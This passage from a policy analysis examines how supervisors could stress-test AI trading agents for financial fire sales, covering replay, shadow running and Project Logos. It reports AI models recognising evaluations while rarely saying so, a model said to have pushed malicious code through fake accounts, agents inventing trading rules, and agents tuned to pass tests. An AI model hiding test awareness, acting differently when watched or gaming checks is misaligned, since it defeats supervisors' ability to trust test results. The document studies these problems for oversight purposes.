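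Discarding every run in which the model's explanations mention a test would leave in most of the runs in which it recognised one. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but said so in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72 per cent of the time and said so in 11 per cent of interactions.

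Keeping only the unsuspicious runs would not work well either, even if a modeller could identify them. With suspicion at 96 per cent, only 40 of 1,000 runs would remain. An estimated selling rate near one half would then have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and those 40 runs might be unusual in other ways. It would be better to vary the clues at random, for example by giving some agents a realistic bank name and others an obviously invented one, and compare their trading.

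Good behaviour in a test can also have more than one explanation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and the AI Security Institute over why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in an evaluation. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have recognised the test. The same doubt would apply if a simulated market stayed calm. Recognising the test could also make agents look less calm than they would be in deployment, since a model that recognises a textbook bank-run game might give the textbook answer and withdraw.

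There is much less evidence about trading than about safety tests. DXAP had both paper and real-money accounts, but Barton and colleagues analysed them as one population, so their results don't show whether agents traded differently when the money was real. An LLM has no savings to lose, and Lopez-Lira reports that LLM traders don't care about money unless instructed to, so real stakes may change an LLM's behaviour less than a person's. Researchers could test this by telling otherwise identical agents, at random, that their account is real or simulated.

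### Changes between the test and the crisis

Even if a firm never updates its model, its agents' behaviour can change, because each agent builds up a history.

Before Terminal Pro launched, the team had reduced invented rules from 57 to 3 per cent of sell decisions. Once the agents were trading real money, Barton and colleagues found fabrications in 13.3 per cent of trades at first and 6.1 per cent three weeks later, although the model, prompt template and software stayed the same for all 21 days. The figures before and after launch are only roughly comparable because they count different kinds of decision.

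The agents' portfolios also became more alike. The average overlap between pairs rose from 0.30 to 0.47, on a scale where 0 means two portfolios share no coins and 1 means they hold the same ones. This is probably partly because some coins were eliminated. Even so, a crash simulated with the first day's portfolios would have understated how many agents later held the same coins.

An agent's memory can preserve instructions that no longer apply. One DXAP agent took 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and it still cited that strategy three weeks later. A test that started the agent with an empty memory would not have shown this behaviour.

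Some evidence also suggests stability. The four Hygentra agents took about as much declared risk after losses as before, and Naja and colleagues found that this risk stayed broadly stable across calm and volatile months, including during a 29 per cent fall in the market. Each agent had a written strategy, a stop-loss for each position and a limit of five open positions, whereas DeepSeek, whose risk changed so much between 2025 and 2026, chose its own trade sizes and stop-losses.

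### The mix of agents in the market

A simulation can reproduce every agent's behaviour correctly and still mispredict the market if it includes the agents in the wrong proportions. Suppose one AI system makes funds sell 80 per cent of their bonds after a shock and another makes them sell 10 per cent. If the first manages 30 per cent of the bonds and the second manages the rest, funds sell 31 per cent in total. If the first manages 70 per cent, they sell 59 per cent. Neither total includes the further sales that lower prices would cause.

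In the simulations by Ross and colleagues, misleading commentary also did more damage to prices as the overall share of AI traders grew.

Terminal Pro shows how a single model behaves with real money. On the third day, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same coin, FEET, within an hour. They could not communicate, but they all read the same market data, and each purchase raised the trading volume that the others saw. The rush could have come from copying, from similar responses to shared information, or from both. Barton and colleagues had seen similar rushes in an earlier simulation with play money, so this form of herding occurred both in simulation and with real money.

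About 93 per cent of the agents' trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying a coin and others were selling it. All the agents used the same Qwen model, but they held different portfolios and their customers had chosen different settings. A simulation of 3,454 identical agents would have missed much of this two-way trading. A real market would also contain people, older trading programs and other LLMs.

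Nof1 found that the correlations between models varied from one run to the next, so even good data on the mix of models in use might not show how closely they trade together. Surveys of which systems firms have adopted can narrow the range of plausible mixes, but the mix may change once a crisis begins. Terminal Pro's customers could pause their agents at any time. If frightened fund managers did the same, the market might lose AI buyers as well as AI sellers.

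### What firms say and what they do

Predicting human behaviour has similar difficulties. The Bank of England accepts that bank managers might be more cautious in a live crisis than they were in its 2024 exercise. A firm may also want to look prudent to its supervisor. Its staff, limits and positions can change before a crisis.

AI makes part of the problem easier, because a supervisor can run the deployed software a thousand times, whereas a risk committee will answer once or twice and remember its earlier answer. But AI systems may all make the same error. If 50 firms each misjudge their own sales by about 20 percentage points, some too high and some too low, and the errors are independent, the average is off by only about 20/√50, or 2.8 points. If 50 funds use one model that sells 20 points less whenever it classifies a scenario as a test, the average is off by the full 20 points.

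Firms run by people can also make the same mistake at the same time, for example by all assuming that the same bank will lend to them. Breeden argues that AI makes exercises with real market participants more important, because participants can react as they learn what others have done. Such an exercise could also include the managers who would decide whether to switch off an AI system.

### Replay, shadow running and live pilots

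Researchers can test the premises in several ways without waiting for a crisis. The method that takes the fewest resources is log replay, in which they give a model the exact inputs that a deployed agent received. This shows whether a new version would act differently in the same situations. If the model is unchanged, comparing the replayed decisions with the original ones can also show whether the test itself affects behaviour.

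Each situation needs several replays. In one experiment by Barton and colleagues, models had to choose a trade three times in each of 280 recorded situations. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35 per cent of them, and two Qwen models changed theirs in about 90 to 95 per cent. A single answer that differs from the log could therefore be chance variation. Replay also becomes inaccurate after the first different decision. If the original agent held its bonds and the replayed one sells them, the next recorded input still shows the bonds in the portfolio.

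In shadow running, a copy of the agent receives the same inputs as the live system at the same time, but its orders never reach the market. If the inputs are identical, the copy cannot distinguish the test from live operation, so shadow running is the best of these methods for dealing with evaluation awareness. A firm could also change one input on an otherwise normal day, for example by telling the copy that a lender has cancelled its credit line, although the copy might detect the test if the news didn't mention the cancellation. Shadow running cannot show how the copy's orders would have moved prices or how other traders would have responded.

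A small live pilot produces real trades, with real costs and delays. *OOM-RL* (2026) describes a trading system that did well in simulation but suffered a large loss when it began trading daily in a real market, where trading costs reduced its returns. A pilot would reveal such a problem before much money was at risk. But small orders barely move prices, so a pilot provides little evidence about a fire sale. A pilot will also probably miss a severe crisis. If one begins every ten years on average, a six-month pilot has about a 5 per cent chance of including the start of one.

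A supervisor can test a simulation by registering its forecasts before the events they predict. Before a central bank announcement, for example, the supervisor could record a forecast that certain AI-run funds will cut their bond holdings by 2 to 5 per cent if yields rise by a given amount. If the supervisor registers 20 such forecasts with ranges meant to be right nine times out of ten, about 18 should come true. If only 12 do, the simulation's ranges are too narrow.

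Registration also prevents researchers from choosing the forecast after seeing the data. Barton and colleagues had to retract three of their own results. For one finding, the estimated probability of getting a result that strong by chance rose from 0.7 per cent to 19 per cent, then fell to 2.8 per cent, as they rechecked it over time. If they had stopped at the first figure, they would have been far too confident in the finding. Forecasts of ordinary trading days cannot show that a simulation works in a crash, but repeated failures on those days would be a good reason not to trust it in one.

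### Predictions that are more likely to carry over

Predictions about fixed settings are the most likely to carry over to deployment. In Terminal Pro, agents on the lowest setting for trade size spent about 2 per cent of their available money per purchase, and those on the highest spent about 95 per cent. All five sliders affected real trading in the intended direction. Clear written rules can also change behaviour as intended. When Wang told a GPT-5.6 Luna agent to keep 30 per cent of its money in cash in uncertain or falling markets, the agent held a smaller share in stocks in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points.

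A fixed setting can make dangerous behaviour predictable. DXAP agents mostly set their leverage according to the risk slider. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by market volatility and found that the median leverage was 5 in every group. The share of positions that ended in forced closure rose from 0.7 per cent in the calmest group to 4.3 per cent in the most volatile. A supervisor could reasonably predict from this that the agents would not borrow less as markets became more volatile, and that more of them would become forced sellers.

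A model's general trading style carries over somewhat less reliably. In Nof1's trial runs in 2025, Claude rarely bet on falling prices, Gemini traded most often and Qwen took the largest positions. In the contest that followed, Gemini made 238 trades and Claude made 38, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. In a later contest with American technology shares, Claude still mostly bet on rising prices and Qwen still used high leverage. But how often a model traded varied with the set-up. Under one prompt in the later contest, Qwen made 1,418 trades while Grok made 158.

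Profits carry over least reliably from simulation to deployment. In the 2025 contest, each model started with $10,000, and Qwen and DeepSeek had roughly doubled their money by 27 October. When the contest ended a week later, Qwen's profit was $2,232 and DeepSeek's was $489, while the other four models had lost between $3,081 and $6,267. In the later contest, models made money in only 6 of 32 results, and together they lost about a third of their capital.

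Suppose a simulation predicts that a fund's AI will reach its daily sales limit if gilt yields jump by one percentage point, and that gilt prices will then fall by another 4 per cent. The first prediction depends mainly on one firm's software and settings, which shadow running can check. The second also depends on how much every other firm sells and who buys, so it deserves much less confidence.

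## How a supervisor could run such a test

The UK House of Commons Treasury Committee has already recommended, in its inquiry into AI in financial services, that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, carry out "AI-specific stress testing" to prepare firms for market shocks driven by AI.

Breeden (2026) replied for the Bank on 1 April 2026 in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejecting the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. She agreed that stress testing was valuable but did not promise a separate AI stress test. The Bank would study how AI might affect the economy and markets, use the results in its existing stress tests, and add AI scenarios to its tests of cyber defences. In this work, AI is the source of the shock. AI makes the decisions only in the simulations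 that the Bank was working on with foreign counterparts, which examine when AI trading agents might herd and so amplify a crisis.

### Project Logos and work elsewhere

In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, announced *Project Logos* (2026), a collaboration between the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and two centres of the BIS Innovation Hub. LLM agents will manage portfolios in a simulated market, and the researchers will compare them with rule-based managers under controlled conditions. They want to know how the LLM agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

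According to its poster, the BIS's *Project Logos* also aims to study amplification under stress and try out ways to change the agents' behaviour. The project plans to produce a working proof of concept and a report on the simulator, the experiments, the agents' behaviour and how to measure it. The project page lists Logos as ongoing and gives no results.

Logos's comparison with rule-based managers is a strength because it can show whether the LLM changes the result. But the agents are generic, so Logos cannot show what any particular fund's software would do. It also covers only portfolio allocation, so it will probably reveal little about deposit runs or banks that stop lending to one another.

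Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in November that AI agents could speed up deposit runs, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that research published by the ECB found that firms sharing an AI provider could face common risks even when they used it for different tasks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption. These include testing and incident management inside firms, whereas a system-wide test would examine what happens between firms.

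In its November 2026 Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of interacting agents. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. The Bank has not chosen a subject for its next system-wide exploratory scenario, but Claims Journal reports that turmoil caused by AI is one of the options.

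### How much firms let agents do

The best recent evidence on adoption in Britain is a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. A firm can appear in more than one row of the table.

| What firms let AI agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
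|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within preset rules | 46% |
| Act, with a person approving certain actions | 22% |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement | 2% |

At most 9 per cent of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, make payments or approve outcomes for customers. Productivity and coding agents were the most common kinds, so the 46 per cent figure does not measure how many firms have software trading on its own.

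These figures count firms, so a supervisor planning a test would also need to know how much money each system controls. Two per cent of 105 is about two firms, which would matter more if they were large dealers in government bonds than if they were small insurers. The survey covers only firms' own agents, so it would not count an assistant that a customer uses to move savings between banks.

### Four ways to run the test

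A supervisor could run a generic simulation, as in Logos, or ask firms to test their own agents on a common scenario. It could instead query firms' systems directly, or include AI agents in a joint exercise with people. These designs differ in the data and powers the supervisor would need.

| Design | Data needed | Powers needed | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic simulation | Public AI models and typical portfolios | None beyond normal research | What could make AI agents sell together? |
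| Firm-run test | Firms' actual agents, settings, positions and records | Authority to request results, or firms' consent | What would the systems now in use do at given prices? |
| Direct query | Continuous access to test copies of firms' systems | Probably new legal powers, or detailed agreements | How do likely reactions change from day to day? |
| Joint exercise | As for a firm-run test, plus the time of firms' managers | Cooperation from many kinds of firm | How do AI systems, managers and lenders react to one another? |

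A generic simulation is quick to start and easy to repeat. The supervisor can give every agent the same model, then give them a mix of models, and see how total selling changes. But it fails the first of the five conditions for predicting deployed behaviour, because the simulated agents are not the ones firms use.

A firm-run test uses the real agents. Each firm feeds the scenario to an isolated copy of its own agent and reports the orders the copy tries to place. Firms keep their software to themselves, and the supervisor doesn't have to rebuild 20 products. But each firm tests its agent alone, so the supervisor has to work out how one firm's sales would affect the others.

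The idea of querying firms' AI systems directly comes from Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability*. They argue that the authorities are at a disadvantage because private firms have more expertise, more computing power and increasingly better data. Their remedy includes AI engines run by the authorities and "AI-to-AI links". Through such a link, a supervisor's system could describe a crisis to a test copy of a fund's trading agent and receive its response within seconds. It could try a thousand variations and repeat them the next day, after the fund's holdings had changed.

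Speed is the main attraction, but the links between the supervisor and the agents would be valuable targets for hackers. The questions could also reveal what worries the supervisor. If a central bank suddenly asked every fund's agent how it would respond to the failure of one named bank, staff at the funds might conclude that the bank was in trouble. The supervisor would have to ask about many banks all the time so no single question stood out.

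A joint exercise would extend the Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario. Some participants would answer as before, others would let their AI agents respond, and managers could overrule an agent or switch it off. In her June speech, Breeden said it was probably unrealistic to rely on a person to check every action an agent takes. The exercise could show which actions people would have time to check. The main difficulty is pace, because an agent might make hundreds of decisions before a risk committee meets. The organisers could let the software run for a simulated hour, pause it for people to respond, and then continue.

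Supervisors also have limited power over the companies that make the AI models. Britain has a regime for overseeing critical suppliers to the financial system, but the Treasury had not designated any by the time of Breeden's letter in April. A supervisor might therefore depend on an AI company's goodwill to keep an old version of a model available for testing.

For systems already in use, a firm-run test looks like the best place to start. It uses the actual software and doesn't require permanent links or months of managers' time.

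### From scenario to report

Suppose the Bank of England wants to know whether AI-run bond funds would turn a fall in gilt prices into a fire sale. The danger is realistic even without AI. In November, the Bank reported signs that hedge funds had helped push up French government bond yields by cutting their borrowing. The effect on gilts had been limited, but many of these funds follow similar strategies in several countries.

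A firm-run test with 20 funds could go like this:

1. The Bank asks each fund which AI systems can trade gilts, how much money they control, what limits they have and who approves their orders.
2. Staff invent a crisis and turn it into price feeds, news stories and demands for collateral, in the format that each system normally receives. They keep it secret until the test.
3. Each fund runs the crisis on an isolated copy of its system 100 times at each of four price falls. The people who normally approve orders review a sample.
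4. The Bank collects the orders, adds them up and estimates how far the sales would push prices down.
5. It repeats the calculation with simple rule-based agents and other estimates of how sales affect prices.

This makes 8,000 runs (20 × 4 × 100). If an agent sells in 30 of its 100 runs at a given price, the estimated probability of a sale has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

The fourth step brings back the feedback that testing each agent alone leaves out. If every £1 billion of sales lowers prices by another 0.25 per cent, then

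total price fall = initial fall + 0.25 × sales in £ billions

The results in the table are invented. Sales rise sharply between 6 and 8 per cent because many agents reach a loss limit in that range, and after 10 per cent they have nothing left to sell.

| Price fall the agents see | Total sales | Resulting fall after an initial 4% | Resulting fall after an initial 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | £4 billion | 5.0% | – |
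| 6% | £6 billion | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| 8% | £20 billion | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 10% | £24 billion | 10.0% | 11.0% |

Prices settle when the fall the agents see matches the fall their sales produce. Assuming that sales change evenly between the tested prices, an initial fall of 4 per cent grows to about 5.3 per cent and stops. An initial fall of 5 per cent grows to 6.3, 6.9, 8.1 and 10.1 per cent, and stops at 11. The extra percentage point roughly doubles the final fall but raises the agents' first sales only from £4 billion to £5 billion, so a report that gave only first-round sales would not show the danger.

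The smaller shock isn't completely safe either. If something else, such as a false rumour, pushed the total fall past about 6.7 per cent, each round of sales would lower prices and trigger more sales until prices had fallen 10 per cent.

The result also depends on how much sales lower prices, which testing the funds' software can't reveal. If each £1 billion of sales lowered prices by 0.15 per cent instead of 0.25, the price fall from the larger shock would stop at 5.9 per cent. The Bank should therefore report the range of price effects for which the fire sale occurs, along with the AI versions tested and the share of the market they cover. It could publish the totals and tell each fund privately that its loss limit is close to those of many other funds, without naming those funds.

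### Pauses, emergency lending and capital

The most useful immediate result would be the cluster of loss limits between 6 and 8 per cent. The Bank could confirm it by reading the funds' settings, without relying on the simulated crash. Jonathan Hall of the Financial Policy Committee told MPs in October 2025 that if the Bank saw a problem, it would usually speak to the firms first and then to regulators (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). That approach suits this result, since funds could spread out their limits without a new law.

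A supervisor could also use the test to design a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading after a large price move. Breeden has raised the possibility of similar market-wide limits or halts on trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. Suppose a rule pauses the AI agents' orders once prices have fallen 6 per cent, and other investors buy £3 billion of gilts during the pause. Prices initially fall 5 per cent, and the agents' first sales deepen the fall to 6.3 per cent, which triggers the pause. The purchases reduce the fall to 5.5 per cent, and it settles at about 5.7 per cent after trading resumes. If the pause is instead triggered by a fall of 8 per cent, the same purchases come too late, and prices end about 10 per cent down.

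The pause helps only if buyers appear, because otherwise it just delays the sales. Agents that know about the rule might also sell earlier, before a pause can stop them, so the Bank would have to tell the agents about the rule and repeat the test.

Danielsson and Uthemann also recommend automatic standing facilities, through which a central bank provides support without waiting for officials to decide. In this example, a facility that automatically bought £3 billion of gilts at the 6 per cent mark would have the same effect as the private buyers. The test could help the Bank choose the facility's size and trigger. But funds that expect a rescue may take more risk, which a test based on their current holdings would not show.

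The results can also guide monitoring. If the test shows that clustered loss limits are dangerous, the supervisor can collect those limits every month, which costs far less than repeating the whole exercise. Breeden has suggested going further, with a "digital twin" of the financial system that simulates how its participants interact.

Nagaraj and Lee doubt that monitoring or circuit breakers are enough. They prove that, in their model, the chance of an irreversible disaster is the same under every policy that acts only while the agents are running, so they conclude that authorities should limit dependence on any one AI model in advance. The proof assumes that nobody can intercept the harmful action. That is reasonable for a payment that can't be recalled, but a fire sale consists of many separate orders, so a pause can still stop the later ones. Kohli's simulations also suggest that variety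 in risk settings may matter more than variety in AI providers. The argument for acting in advance is sound, but funds' loss limits may be a better target than their choice of model.

The case for using such tests to set capital requirements is much weaker. Suppose a simulation implies that AI-driven sales would lower a bank's capital ratio by 0.3 percentage points, but reasonable changes to the prompts or price effects produce estimates from 0.1 to 0.9 points. For a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, that is a range of £100 million to £900 million. A supervisor could not defend a precise requirement on that basis. Raising bank capital would also not change the funds' loss limits. Nagaraj and Lee likewise measure risk as the set of safeguard combinations that would be acceptable, rather than as a single amount of capital.

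### Whether to start now

The first argument for waiting is that most of the systems a test would study do not exist yet, if only two of the 105 firms in the survey have broadly autonomous agents. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article from November, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. Human traders consider agentic traders "a long way off", partly because an agent could go rogue, according to St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026).

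This is a good argument against running a large compulsory exercise today, but a weaker one against preparing for one. System-wide exercises take well over a year, and the adoption survey runs only every two years. If the share of firms with broadly autonomous agents doubled every six months, it would rise from 2 per cent to 32 per cent between surveys. Nobody knows whether adoption will grow that fast, but in April the Financial Policy Committee thought the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly".

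Sales can also coincide when AI only advises people, because managers at several funds may follow similar advice. In the survey, 80 per cent of firms used agents to support human decisions. Some institutions already restrict outside agents' access to customers' accounts, according to Business Quarter. These limits would slow an automated run on a bank, although customers could still withdraw their money by hand on an agent's advice.

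Critics can object that the models are too weak. No simulation of AI traders has correctly predicted a crash, and a dramatic but wrong result could lead a supervisor to impose a harmful rule. This objection is a strong reason not to base capital requirements or permanent trading restrictions on the results. It matters less when the test points to something staff can check directly, such as many loss limits set near the same level.

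Supervisors also have limited money and staff. A central bank with few AI specialists might reasonably put them on cyber defence first. Breeden called the cyber abilities of AI agents her most immediate concern for financial stability, and firms in the survey ranked the amplification of cyber risk as the most significant systemic danger.

On balance, the evidence supports starting with a generic simulation such as Logos, which a research team can build without the cooperation of 50 firms. Staff who build one will be better prepared to test real products later. Meanwhile, supervisors could ask firms which agents can trade or move money, how much they control and who sets their limits. Many firms may struggle to answer. Only 24 per cent of those surveyed said they had a deep understanding of the AI systems they bought from outside suppliers, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.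 A firm-run test would become worthwhile once agents controlled enough money in one market to move its prices, even if most firms still used no agents.

### Firms that tune their agents to the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests. A fund could do something similar with a trading agent, and more easily. Adding one line to the prompt, telling the agent to hold its bonds if a large hedge fund fails, might be enough to pass a test based on that event.

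Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) warn that AI lets firms optimise against existing regulations. A fund with a copy of last year's scenario could run its agent through it thousands of times and keep whichever settings looked safest. Staff told to improve the agent's score might do this routinely, without intending to deceive anyone. The AI model could also detect the test without the fund's help.

Keeping a scenario secret helps, but only the first time it is used. The Bank could write a set of related scenarios that differ in which firm fails, the order of events and the wording of the news, then draw one at random on the day of the test. An agent that holds its bonds when a hedge fund fails but sells them when an insurer's failure causes the same losses has probably been tuned to one scenario.

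Supervisors also need to check that the fund has submitted the agent it actually uses. They can replay situations from the fund's trading records and compare the submitted agent's choices with the recorded ones. Suppose the real agent would repeat its recorded choice 80 per cent of the time, but the submitted agent matches the record only 60 per cent of the time. Over 100 situations, chance could explain a gap of about 8 points from the expected 80, so a gap of 20 would justify an investigation. An agent altered to behave differently only in a crisis would probably pass this check, so supervisors should also add some bad news during shadow running.

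Another reason to use early tests to explore is that low stakes reduce the temptation to cheat. A fund that expects a private conversation about its loss limits has less reason to disguise its agent than one that expects a higher capital requirement or public criticism.

Tuning is welcome if it also changes what the agent does in real trading, but even then it can create a new danger if every fund tunes to the same target. Suppose the Bank praises funds whose agents keep their bonds until prices have fallen 8 per cent, and all 20 funds move their limits to 8 per cent. Small shocks become safer, but any shock that reaches 8 per cent now makes all the funds sell at once. The same could happen if supervisors persuaded firms to build one public policy goal into every agent, which Breeden's letter raises as a possible way to reduce herding. A supervisor should therefore judge the funds' limits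 as a group and reward funds for spreading them out, even if some agents then sell earlier than the supervisor would like.
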